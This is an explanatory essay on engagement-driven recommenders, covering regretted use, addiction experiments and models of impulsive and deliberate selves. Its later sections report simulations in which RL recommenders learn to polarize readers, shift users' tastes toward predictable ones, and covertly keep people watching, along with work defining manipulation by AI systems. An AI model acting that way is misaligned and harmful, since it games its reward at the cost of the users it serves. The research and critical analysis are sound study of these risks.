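| Group | Treatment of tolerance | Change in next-day return | Change in time on platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| 2 | Negative | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| 3 | Weak positive | +0.15% | +0.03% |
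| 4 | Weak positive | +0.58% | −1.77% |

This was a controlled test, unlike the comparison of weeks, so it can show that relabeling the clicks caused a change. The average return rate rose in all four groups, but the daily results ranged from −1.82 to +2.70 percent, with a fall on seven of the 28 days, and the paper gives no margins of error. The test also can't show which treatment works better, because the first two groups ran in spring and the other two in late summer.

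The researchers suggest that time spent fell because the model had removed minutes of indecision that were worth nothing to users. That fits the results, but they acknowledge as a limitation that they did not ask users about satisfaction or regret. The test does suggest that a feed can lose viewing time and gain return visits at once, so a company that judged the change by time alone might have rejected it.

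### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

The relabeling applies to people who watch less than usual. It doesn't help someone who watches a video to the end and wishes they hadn't, because the model still counts that view as a full positive. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model such cases mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They compare the user to a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips while hoping the host won't refill it.

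Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a deliberate self. If an item appealed to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the deliberate self, which gets value from only a limited number of items, decides whether to continue.

Three quantities describe the feed. Value, v, is what an average item is worth to the deliberate self while that self is still interested. Span, q, is the chance that the deliberate self remains interested after each item. Moreishness, p, is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, from "moreish", a British word for food that makes people want more. A fourth quantity, W, is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.

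A session then has two parts. In the first, the deliberate self is still interested, and the user sees 1/(1−q) items on average and gains v − W from each. In the second, only the impulsive self keeps the user there. This part lasts p/(1−p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the two parts gives

session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

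If the net value would be negative, the deliberate self foresees this and doesn't open the app. The table below shows the formulas' results for three invented feeds, with W set to 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Items wanted | Items after that | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| More pull, less value | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
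| More lasting interest | 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 15 |

Either change to the original feed makes the average session 50% longer. With more pull and less value, the user loses nearly all the benefit of visiting, while with more lasting interest the benefit rises from 9 to 15. The company cannot tell from session length alone which change has happened.

The company might not learn that it has made a feed too moreish until users quit. If it keeps raising moreishness in the feed with more pull, sessions keep getting longer until they average almost ten items, when p is about 0.83. At 0.84, the net value is negative and the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net value of zero. This would explain why some of an app's heaviest users abruptly delete their accounts.

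The model assumes that the platform wants to make users happy and takes long sessions as evidence that it has, so all of this can happen even if the company isn't greedy.

### When longer sessions do mean more value

With no moreishness and a fixed value per item, a session gets longer only when the deliberate self stays interested for longer, so engagement rises and falls with the user's benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that when the content that produces the longest sessions differs from the content that is best for the user, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. A series of instructional videos that drags out what one short video could have explained is an example of the second case, because it wastes people's time without tempting them.

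It follows that maximizing engagement is fairly safe when no available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. The paper puts a limit on the loss. If p never exceeds a, and every item's average value is within b of some typical value v₀, the user loses at most

2b × (session length with the best content) + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

If a = 0.05, b = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and the best session is ten items long, the limit is about 2.2 and the best session is worth about 20 to the user. If a company maximized session length under these conditions, the user would lose at most about a tenth of the possible benefit.

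Moreishness isn't always bad. A gripping documentary may appeal to both selves. In one of the paper's examples, value increases with moreishness, and the user benefits as moreishness rises until the unwanted items outweigh the better ones.

Some of the model's assumptions are debatable. The model includes only the deliberate self's benefit, so the pleasure of an impulsive half hour counts for nothing unless the user endorses it on reflection. It also assumes that people can judge roughly how much they will benefit from a visit and stay away when it isn't worthwhile. Someone who keeps expecting the next visit to be better could keep using an app that leaves them worse off for much longer than the model allows. Finally, the model treats p, q and v as fixed during a session, although a real feed can change what it shows as the user's interest fades.

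### The same seconds, different responses

Suppose a recommender detects that someone has lingered for 40 seconds on a video about a celebrity's divorce. If they are interested, they might welcome more on the subject. If they are hesitating, a clearer description might help them decide. If they are only tolerating the video, a change of subject would serve them better. If they are watching on impulse and would, on reflection, like to stop, even a well-chosen next video would be unwelcome.

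*Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on recommenders and authenticity, argues that watch time and dwell time barely count as decisions. A person can enjoy a video or "hate-watch" it, and the system may recommend more of the same either way. A recommender trained to prevent exits has the same problem, as in the earlier example of the two clips. If more gossip keeps both the interested and the compulsive viewer watching, training rewards the system for showing it to both.

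### Training a feed against one's own impulses

Some users know that a feed learns from what they do, and change their behavior to influence what it recommends. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. They told about half of the 657 people in their final sample that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the rest that the study was about the general public's tastes. Both groups heard random songs, so differences in their behavior couldn't come from differences in the music.

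People who expected personal recommendations pressed "like" or "dislike" 3.6 more times on average, skipped three more songs within five seconds, and listened to each song for less time. In another part of the experiment, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm gave special weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it gave special weight to listening time. The first group used the two buttons 11.7 times on average and the second group 6.4 times. Dwell time and likes therefore depend partly on how users believe the system will use them. Nearly half the participants also reported trying to influence real platforms, and some said they ignored things they liked to avoid seeing too many more of them.

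Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of Chinese apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. To influence their feeds, 20 ignored or swiped past posts, 21 used the "Not interested" button, and four adjusted how long they stayed on a post. Twelve left an app for a while or switched to another when its recommendations became too repetitive or no longer suited them. One of them wanted to let the system "cool down". Such users may be leaving to get a better feed or to depend on it less, so a recommender would be wrong to treat every exit as a failure to hold someone's attention.

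Their efforts didn't always work. One participant who finished a long video had to mark related posts as "Not interested" several times before its influence faded. Another thought the platform reduced unwanted posts only slightly at first to see whether users would notice. Three people had turned personalization off, either for privacy or to avoid addiction, but all three turned it back on because the feed had become less relevant and engaging. These accounts come from a small group of mostly young, active users, so they don't establish how often steering fails.

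*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes the burden of steering an algorithm for users whose impulsive behavior misrepresents what they want. In its model, the user's deliberate self decides whether to start an item, but the impulsive self decides how long to stay. The algorithm is designed to maximize viewing time and learns from which items the user accepts.

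A hypothetical user watches a tempting video for ten minutes once she starts it, and a more rewarding one for four. She values the tempting video at 8 and the rewarding one at 10. If she always accepts both, the algorithm gets more watch time by showing her the tempting video. To make the rewarding video the better choice for the algorithm, she must accept the tempting one less than 40 percent of the time, so that it yields fewer than four minutes on average. Each time she refuses, she loses the 8 she would have got from watching.

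Refusing is harder to justify when the algorithm's expectations come mainly from other people who do want the tempting video. She may then have to refuse it every time. Shirali shows that this is worthwhile only if the number of recommendations that she effectively plans ahead is greater than

(value of the rewarding item) / (difference in value between the two)

which is 10/2 = 5 in the example. If the tempting video were worth 9 to her, she would need to plan more than ten recommendations ahead. The hardest content to escape in this model is therefore nearly as good as what the user would prefer. People who don't look that far ahead accept the tempting item every time, and the algorithm goes on showing it.

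A button that lets users signal disinterest with little effort makes this easier. If pressing it lowers the user's utility by 0.2, the required horizon in the example falls from 5 to 3.5. She can press the button and still watch the tempting video some of the time, because she no longer has to communicate through refusals alone. Shirali assumes that the algorithm understands such signals and responds in the way that best serves its own objective, but participants in Li and colleagues' study sometimes had to repeat themselves. The model also lets the deliberate self decide whether to start each item, a choice that autoplay removes. The burden may therefore be heavier in practice than in the example.

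### Whether richer signals would solve the problem

Large recommenders can combine lingering with other signals, such as skips, hidden posts, survey answers and what people do later. Together, these should help distinguish cases that one signal confuses. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that its earlier methods of inferring interest achieved only 48.3 percent precision when checked against users' survey answers. A company that has such answers can use them to train a better model.

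Kleinberg and colleagues suggest other ways to tell the cases apart. If sessions get longer but fewer people open the app, the feed may have become more moreish. A company can also interrupt a session briefly, which gives the deliberate self a chance to leave. Sessions in both feeds average nine items. In the feed with more pull, four of those items come after the deliberate self has lost interest, compared with one in the feed with more lasting interest. A pause before a randomly chosen item would therefore end about 44 percent of sessions in the first feed and 11 percent in the second.

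Such signals are more reliable for identifying a problem with a feed than for identifying one person's state of mind. Someone may skip a song quickly because they dislike it, or because they like it but don't want ten more. Pressing "Not interested" takes effort, and some of Li and colleagues' participants swiped past unwanted posts instead because it was quicker. People may return out of habit, and survey answers about single videos can miss regret over a whole session.

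A recommender that could detect when users were only tolerating what they watched might switch topics so that they wasted less time, or look for something they would find harder to stop watching. The choice depends on its reward, and a reward based on watch time alone would favor the second.

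## How much use people would rather avoid

The model of an impulsive and a deliberate self allows for use that people regret, but it doesn't show how common such use is. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure this with an experiment on about 2,000 American adults. They estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of the participants' time on social media.

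### A payment and a set of limits

The economists recruited participants in spring 2020 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that mentioned neither phones nor social media. Participants were 18 to 64 years old, had Android phones, and installed an app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day at the start. The analysis covers the 1,933 people who finished the study. In the first survey, 42 percent said they used their phones the right amount. Nearly all the others said they used them too much, and on average they wanted to cut their use by 34 percent.

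A random quarter of participants were offered $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of the six apps over three weeks, up to $150 in total. That is about $2.50 for each hour of use given up. They learned of the offer three weeks before it took effect.

Separately, a randomly chosen 60 percent of participants got a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Limits took effect the next day, and an app closed when its time ran out. Some people could extend a limit at once, others had to wait up to 20 minutes, and a fifth couldn't extend it at all. The surveys guided people through setting limits, but nobody had to set any.

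While the payments lasted, people who could earn them used the six apps 56 minutes (39 percent) less per day than those who could not. The gap was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. The tool for limiting use reduced it by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. In the final weeks, 78 percent of the people with the tool still had limits strict enough to cut into their original use. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

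### Separating habit from self-control

Economists define addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something now increases the desire to use it later. A self-control problem means that people use more than they would have chosen in advance. Someone who enjoys chess more the more they play has formed a habit in this sense, but may not want to play less.

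The payment tested for habit formation. The drop in use while people were being paid shows only that they valued some of their time on the apps at less than $2.50 an hour. Once the payment ended, both groups faced the same choice again, so any remaining difference had to come from the weeks of lower use. The limits tested for self-control problems, because people who expect to stick to their plans have little reason to lock themselves out of an app.

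To combine the two results, Allcott and colleagues treat habit as a stock that past use builds up and that fades over time:

next stock = ρ(s + x)

Here s is the current stock, x is use during the current three weeks, and ρ (rho) is the share that carries over. In the simplest version of the model, a person's use is

x = (ξ + ζs + γ − p) / k

where ξ is the person's underlying taste for the apps, ζ is the strength of the habit, p is the price of an hour, and k measures how quickly the value of another hour falls as use rises. Temptation, γ, is extra value that an hour seems to have in the moment but that the person leaves out when planning ahead.

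The payment acted as a price of $2.50 an hour and reduced use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours, so k is 2.50/0.93, or about 2.69. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes, or 0.405 hours, in their first three weeks. If the limits removed all temptation, γ is 2.69 × 0.405, or about $1.09 an hour. A charge of that size would reduce people's use to what they would have chosen in advance.

Habit then magnifies the effect. From how the payment's effect faded, the economists infer that ρ is about 0.30 and that each extra minute in the stock raises daily use by 1.15 minutes. If use stays at x, the stock settles at ρ/(1 − ρ) times x, or about 0.43x. Each minute of lasting reduction therefore reduces use by a further 0.43 × 1.15, or about 0.49 minutes. The total reduction R satisfies R = 24.3 + 0.49R, so R is about 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of 153.

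The 16 percent reduction was measured, but the 31 percent figure and the 48-minute drop depend on the model. The model predicts that the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but the effect shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that motivation may have waned, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. The model's figure could also be too low, since people often extended their limits and the tool probably didn't remove all temptation. Most of the alternative assumptions the economists tried gave larger estimates.

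Individuals also varied widely around the average. According to Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's 2026 brief, *Digital addiction*, self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The participants were 34 years old on average, none was under 18, and the experiment took place before short-video feeds spread across most platforms. The share could be higher on today's feeds, but these data can't show whether it is. The experiment also didn't vary how any app ranked its content, so it can't show how much of the unwanted time was due to recommenders. Some of it could have come from messages, boredom or having a phone within reach.

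An app can do more good than harm even for people who use it too much. The payment improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, a small effect that came mainly from better concentration, with no clear change in happiness or anxiety. The brief puts the cost of overuse in the United States at about $20 billion a year, compared with estimates of $50 billion to over $300 billion for the yearly benefit to users of individual platforms.

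### An addictive stock in short-video data

The idea of a stock of past use comes from an economic theory of addiction in which earlier consumption makes present consumption more attractive. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, apply it to single sessions on short-video apps. They fit the equation

score = aC − ½bC² + wCT

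where C is the logarithm of the time spent on the current video and T is the stock, a sum of the same quantity for earlier videos in the session, with some counting less than others. The number a is the initial gain from watching, and b determines how quickly that gain levels off. The number w measures how much earlier watching adds to the appeal of the current video, and Xu and colleagues regard a user as addicted if w is above zero.

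The paper uses about a million views by 10,000 volunteers on one platform and the records of 1,411 Kuaishou users. In both datasets, w was positive on average. The paper interprets the ratio a/b as the length of an "addiction phase" before fatigue sets in, and puts it at 6.7 minutes for the first dataset and 4.9 minutes for the second. Data from Taobao showed almost no such pattern.

The score is meant to measure how much the user gets out of a video, but it adds a predicted chance of a click to the fraction of the video watched. That fraction depends on the same watch time as C, so the score tends to rise with C whether or not anyone is addicted. The stock is also short-lived. With the paper's main setting, each video in the sum has a tenth of the weight of the one next to it, so T mostly reflects the time spent on a single video. In Allcott and colleagues' model, by contrast, the stock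 carries over from one three-week period to the next.

The equation has no term for temptation, so a positive w could describe either someone engrossed in a good series or someone who wants to stop and can't. The data don't record what users wanted. At most, the paper provides evidence for the habit half of the economists' definition.

Two of its comparisons are also weak. It infers that young people are more susceptible from the fact that they make up 35.9 percent of the users it counts as addicted, compared with 34.1 percent for the middle-aged and 30.0 percent for the old. These shares add up to 100 percent, so they don't show how common addiction is in any age group without the size of that group. The paper also says its durations match an earlier finding that students watched for an average of 5.63 minutes, but that study was about video lectures.

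Xu and colleagues then trained a language model to imitate these users. When they reordered the videos to increase variety, the simulated addiction phase fell from 6.7 to about 2.3 minutes and w became negative. Kim and Lee's students also watched for less time when their recommendations were more varied. However, the simulation has the same problems as the equation used to judge it. Xu and colleagues recommend variety to protect teenagers. For adults, they suggest that platforms could use the same model to "maintain long-term retention without reaching the threshold of burnout".

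### A simulated user with habits and plans

The simulation by Livella and colleagues, which contains no data from real people, builds a conflict into the user and adds a recommender that learns from the result. The user has two estimates of what each action is worth. The habitual estimate comes from rewards the user has received for that action before, and the goal-directed one comes from thinking ahead about its consequences. The user combines them:

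combined value = β × goal-directed value + (1 − β) × habitual value

As an invented example, suppose that opening the app has a habitual value of 3 and a goal-directed value of −2, because the user foresees a wasted evening, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the goal-directed value has weight β and the habitual value has weight 1 − β, a user who picks the option with the higher weighted value opens the app whenever β is below 0.6, despite foreseeing the wasted evening.

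In the simulation, a brief visit can turn into a long one, followed by penalties. The researchers gave the recommender a second component, which was rewarded when the user avoided content and penalized when use went on too long. This reduced addictive behavior, but many users eventually left the platform. When both components learned from every interaction, more users settled into alternating between the app and healthier activities.

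The result shows that such a design can work if people behave like the simulated users. But the researchers could identify addicted users only because they had written the rewards and so knew which choices were best in the long run. A company doesn't have this information about its users, so it would need another way to decide when use had gone on too long.

### Whether "addiction" is the right word

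Doctors use a narrower definition of addiction than economists do. Psychiatric Times (2026) notes that gambling and gaming disorders are formal diagnoses, while social media disorder is not.

The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood asked 380 American Instagram users whether they felt addicted and checked them for symptoms. According to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), 18 percent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted and 5 percent substantially agreed, but only 2 percent had symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood attribute most excessive use to habit, meaning behavior triggered by cues. Economists use "habit formation" more broadly, and it could include learning to use an app better or making more friends on it.

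Anderson and Wood suspect that the news media encourage people to think of themselves as addicted. Over three years they found 4,383 American news articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". In an experiment with another 824 users, those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and the platform more. Anderson told Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech* that thinking in terms of habit also helps people make better choices. As Nature Asia describes it, the experiment measured feelings of control and blame, so it is weaker evidence about what people go on to do.

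How many people appear addicted depends heavily on the test. In Allcott and colleagues' first survey, 41 percent of participants often or always had at least one sign of severe phone addiction, such as losing sleep or failing to cut back, but one sign is not enough for a diagnosis. A study cited in *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* applied the usual criteria for social media addiction to time spent with friends offline, and classified 69 percent of people as addicted to it. In *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025) reject two of the standard criteria, preoccupation with social media and a need for increasing amounts of it.

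Some clinicians disagree. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025), the researcher Esther Rincón lists needing increasing amounts, withdrawal and harmful consequences among the signs of addiction. In Rincón's example, scrolling in bed every night is a habit if the person can skip a night without trouble, but it starts to look like an addiction if skipping makes them restless or irritable. The study of a week's restriction found no increase in people's desire to use social media, which is evidence against withdrawal being common. But it involved only 55 students, according to Nautilus' *Social Media Is Not Heroin*, and none of them had sought treatment for their use.

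Rincón also reports very serious cases in clinical practice, including children and adolescents who are failing at school. Anderson and Wood's figure of 2 percent is a poor guide to how common addiction is among the young, because their participants were 44 years old on average and Psychiatric Times cites estimates of 5 to 20 percent for teenagers.

The 2 percent doesn't contradict the economists' 31 percent, because it is a share of people at risk of a disorder, while the 31 percent is a share of minutes. People who are far from having a disorder can still lose half an hour a day that they had meant to spend otherwise. The distinction between habit and addiction matters more for deciding how to help. Someone whose habit depends on cues may only need to turn off notifications or put the phone out of sight, whereas someone with an addiction may need treatment.

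### What people want on reflection

Anyone who counts unwanted minutes assumes that people's reflective preferences should matter more than what they do in the moment. The philosopher Étienne Brown defends a version of this standard in *Recommended Selves*, using Harry Frankfurt's distinction between desires we simply have and desires we endorse on reflection. People are true to themselves, in one sense, when they act on desires they endorse. In Frankfurt's example, an addict who gives in to a craving they want to be rid of fails to do this. Brown adds that people also need to understand themselves well enough to know what they endorse.

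Watch time reveals little about what users endorse, so Brown thinks a recommender has to ask them what they want, for instance through surveys, a choice of feeds or a conversation. Brown also thinks it should explain its choices. In Brown's example, a progressive Muslim woman named Farah keeps seeing conservative religious posts and concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative. She starts to avoid her relatives, although the feed was only responding to the neighborhood she lives in.

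One objection is that people's considered wishes change, sometimes because of the feed. Brown accepts that some preferences form only when someone asks about them, so a survey may help create the answers it collects. Brown discusses Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realized that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. A feed that followed only her stated wishes might never have shown her these. Brown proposes that the recommender point out such patterns and ask whether the user wants more. This works only if people answer, and many ignore the controls they already have.

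People may also misreport what they want. Anderson and Wood's experiment suggests that what people say about their own control depends partly on the words they have just been given. The answers from Allcott and colleagues' participants varied with how the economists measured their wishes. In the survey, they wanted to use their phones about a fifth less on average. The limits they set would have cut 53 minutes a day from their original use, but their use of the six apps fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because they kept extending the limits. The economists' model treats the earlier plan as what the person really wants. Some extensions were probably lapses, but people may have made others for good reasons they hadn't foreseen, such as a long message from a friend.

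These objections are a reason not to rely on a single survey answer, but they don't make watch time a better guide, because a feed can change what people watch at least as easily as what they endorse. The most convincing evidence comes from choices that people make in advance, give something up for, and stand by later. Most people with the limits tool kept using it for weeks after the last survey, without being paid to.

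In their brief, Allcott and colleagues propose a similar test for individual features. A feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. A company could test autoplay by giving users a week with it and a week without it, then asking whether they want it for the following month. If many of those who watched more with autoplay chose to turn it off, the extra viewing would be poor evidence that autoplay had served them.

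## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

A company can keep people on its feed by showing them more of what they like or by changing their tastes. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, because the app has more videos to match them or because the people who hold them choose more predictably. Suppose an app has many videos of political quarrels and few about pottery. Someone who loves pottery will soon have seen the good ones, so a recommender could keep that person longer by getting them interested in quarrels. This can happen without anyone planning it. If the reward covers a long enough period, a video that shifts someone's taste can keep adding to the reward long after they have watched it, so training favors showing it.

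Researchers have mostly studied recommenders that learn to change their users in simulations, where they know exactly what each user prefers. Later work still relies on ideas from three of these simulations, which date from 2020 to 2022.

### Better predictions or more predictable users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, but also by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Users' interests may shift, or the less predictable users may leave, so accuracy can rise because some people have stopped using the feed.

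The paper calls such an incentive present if the behavior would improve the score, revealed if the system would learn the behavior given enough training, and pursued if the system does it. A system that learns only from the next click isn't rewarded for what happens afterwards, so the incentive to change users should not be revealed.

The experiments showed how a routine engineering step can reveal the incentive. Population-based training, an automated way of tuning models, trains many copies of a model side by side. At intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth and randomly adjusts the settings of every copy. Even if each copy learns only from immediate results, one that has made its own situation easier does better at the next comparison and is therefore more likely to be duplicated.

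In one test, an agent chose between two actions, one of which gave half a point more immediately but reduced the next turn's reward by a full point. An agent that learned only from immediate reward should always have taken the half point, and without the tuning step such agents almost always did. With it, they often gave up the half point for a higher reward on the next turn. Even without the tuning step, agents trained by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, did the same in three of five runs. Training an agent only on immediate reward therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior.

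The researchers also simulated a news feed with several types of user and article. Showing an article at the top always increased the user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less likely to come back depending on how much the top article interested them. Over 20 runs, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner. Users' interests also moved faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60 percent of the time, which suggests that a system has to be fairly capable before it learns to improve its score by changing its users.

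As a remedy, the researchers rotated the copies among separate environments, so that no copy benefited from the changes it had made. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news feed. They stress that interests would have shifted in this simulation under any recommender, because they wrote the rule that way, so their result concerns only the additional shift that tuning caused.

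### Provoking readers first and pleasing them later

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender trained by reinforcement learning. They call it user tampering when such a system influences people's opinions or tastes because doing so makes its later recommendations more successful. A system can learn to tamper if its recommendations change preferences and the change would raise its expected reward. It exploits tampering if it makes at least one choice that the same training would not have produced if recommendations did not change preferences.

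In their simulation, a recommender shows one reader 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for every click. The five possible readers are a strong left-winger, a moderate left-winger, a centrist, and two right-wingers who mirror the left-wing pair. The strong left-winger starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. When left- or right-wing readers see an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles tends to rise, up to 75 percent. This rule simplifies a finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarized.

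The recommender had no access to these probabilities and learned only from clicks. With left-wing readers, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these readers seldom clicked on. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. With right-wing readers, it did the reverse. It showed the centrist, whose tastes it could not change, articles that matched those tastes from the start. It used the same strategy with four readers it had not been trained on.

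A short calculation shows how provoking the reader can increase total clicks. Suppose each opposing article multiplies the reader's chance of clicking on articles from their own side by 1.1 (an invented figure). Showing one to the strongly left-wing reader loses 0.3 expected clicks immediately, because the chance of a click is 0.1 instead of 0.4. It then adds 0.04 to the chance of a click on every later left-wing article, so total expected clicks rise if at least eight of them follow. A recommender that maximizes clicks should therefore provoke the reader when it has 20 articles left to show, but not when it has only five.

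A much cruder recommender earned about as many clicks. It chose at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept settling on the polarizing policy although an alternative was roughly as good. But the crude recommender also showed about three opposing articles during its random phase, so the comparison doesn't show how much either one gained by polarizing people.

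### Steering tastes toward predictable choices

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed that before releasing a recommender, companies estimate how it would change its users and penalize unwanted changes during training.

The researchers represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle. Users started near 130 degrees and tended to choose items close to their taste. Their tastes then drifted toward ones better suited to the items they expected to see. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory of how people choose their own preferences. They made users with tastes around 80 and 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender could earn more from those users.

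To judge a shift in taste, the team needed to know how users' tastes would have changed without a recommender. They used a feed of random items as a stand-in and called the changes under it natural. They then valued each item a user chose by the user's taste at the time, the user's original taste, and the taste the user would have had after the random feed. They trained the penalized recommender on the sum of these three values.

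| Items valued by | Short-sighted policy | RL policy | RL policy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Taste after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The RL policy without a penalty drove users' tastes toward a single point. It produced the most engagement, but users with their original tastes would have gained nothing from the same items. The short-sighted policy, which considered only the next choice, moved tastes in the same direction but less far.

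The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 percent. The paper calls this loss slight, but companies that roll out new systems for a gain of a tenth of a percent would probably disagree. The penalized policy's high total is also less impressive because the researchers trained the policy to maximize it. Whether its users are better off depends on whether their original tastes and a random feed are good standards for judging that.

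A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the team also trained a neural network to infer them from simulated records of what users had seen and chosen. When the team trained the recommender on this network's predictions, the penalty still raised the true total, from 3.36 to 15.52. But the network estimated the unpenalized policy's total at 7.17, more than twice its true value. A company relying on the network would have ranked the two policies correctly but underestimated the harm done by the worse one.

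### When keeping someone counts as manipulation

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four features that a definition of manipulation could use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't settle on a single definition. All four can be applied to the feed in the earlier worked example, which shows a special clip when a user's interest is fading.

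A system has an incentive to influence a user if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. The feed has such an incentive because the special clip makes the user likely to watch several more. That alone doesn't make the clip manipulative. A system may have too little data to learn which influence would increase its reward, and a program that orders math exercises so that pupils learn faster is also rewarded for changing people. An incentive isn't strictly necessary either, since a system could manipulate someone by chance or by imitating manipulative text. The researchers still expect a significant portion of learned manipulation to come from incentives, which makes incentives a sensible place to intervene.

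Intent separates systematic behavior from accidents. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ascribe intent to a system if people can understand it as planning how its behavior will affect some objective. Under one proposed test, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, predicted that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. The planner that Zhao and colleagues built for Alibaba comes close to passing, because it estimates each item's chance of ending the session before choosing one. Many RL systems make no such estimate and learn only how much reward tends to follow each choice. Their internal representations may not correspond to human ideas like boredom or temptation, so inspecting them may not show whether the system has intent.

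Researchers could instead test behavior by changing the simulation so that the special clip no longer affects whether people leave, retraining the feed, and checking whether it still shows the clip to users who are losing interest. If it stops, the clip's effect on leaving was the reason for showing it. But this would establish only that the policy uses the clip to keep people, whether or not they regret watching it.

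Some accounts of manipulation are less strict. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss Baron's work on human manipulators, which requires only that someone pursue an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking at what the designers intended or at effects they could have foreseen, as in negligence. By that standard, a company that had tested the clip and seen why it worked would struggle to blame the algorithm.

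Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to influence them. Most people know that a feed is supposed to hold their attention, but they don't know that it has just picked a clip because it rated them likely to leave. Carroll, Chan and colleagues leave open how much of this a person must be unaware of. They regard influence that someone knows about as persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if the person rejects it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, object that a guilt trip can manipulate people without being hidden. Likewise, a label reading "chosen to keep you watching" might do little to help someone too tired to put the phone down.

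Only harm distinguishes the clip that users welcome from the one they regret. Under a test that Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite, an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* counts staying on a platform against one's own wishes as harm, even if the user loses only time to do the laundry, because the hours add up. *Recommended Selves* describes a similar standard, under which manipulation makes people act in ways they can't endorse on reflection. By either standard, only the regretted clip does harm. It also has an incentive behind it and works covertly, so whether it counts as manipulation depends on how strictly one defines intent.

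### Which version of the user to satisfy

Harm is harder to judge when a feed has changed the user, because the person before the change and the person after it may disagree. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one that the recommender shows him scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one scores +100. The total is zero after two and positive from the third onward. According to the paper, RL recommenders implicitly keep score this way, because they count each click regardless of whether the user's earlier self would have objected.

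The researchers also prove a general result for simple cases in which a user can change once and can't change back. If the changed user yields a higher average reward than the unchanged user ever could, the best policy over a long enough horizon is always to make the change.

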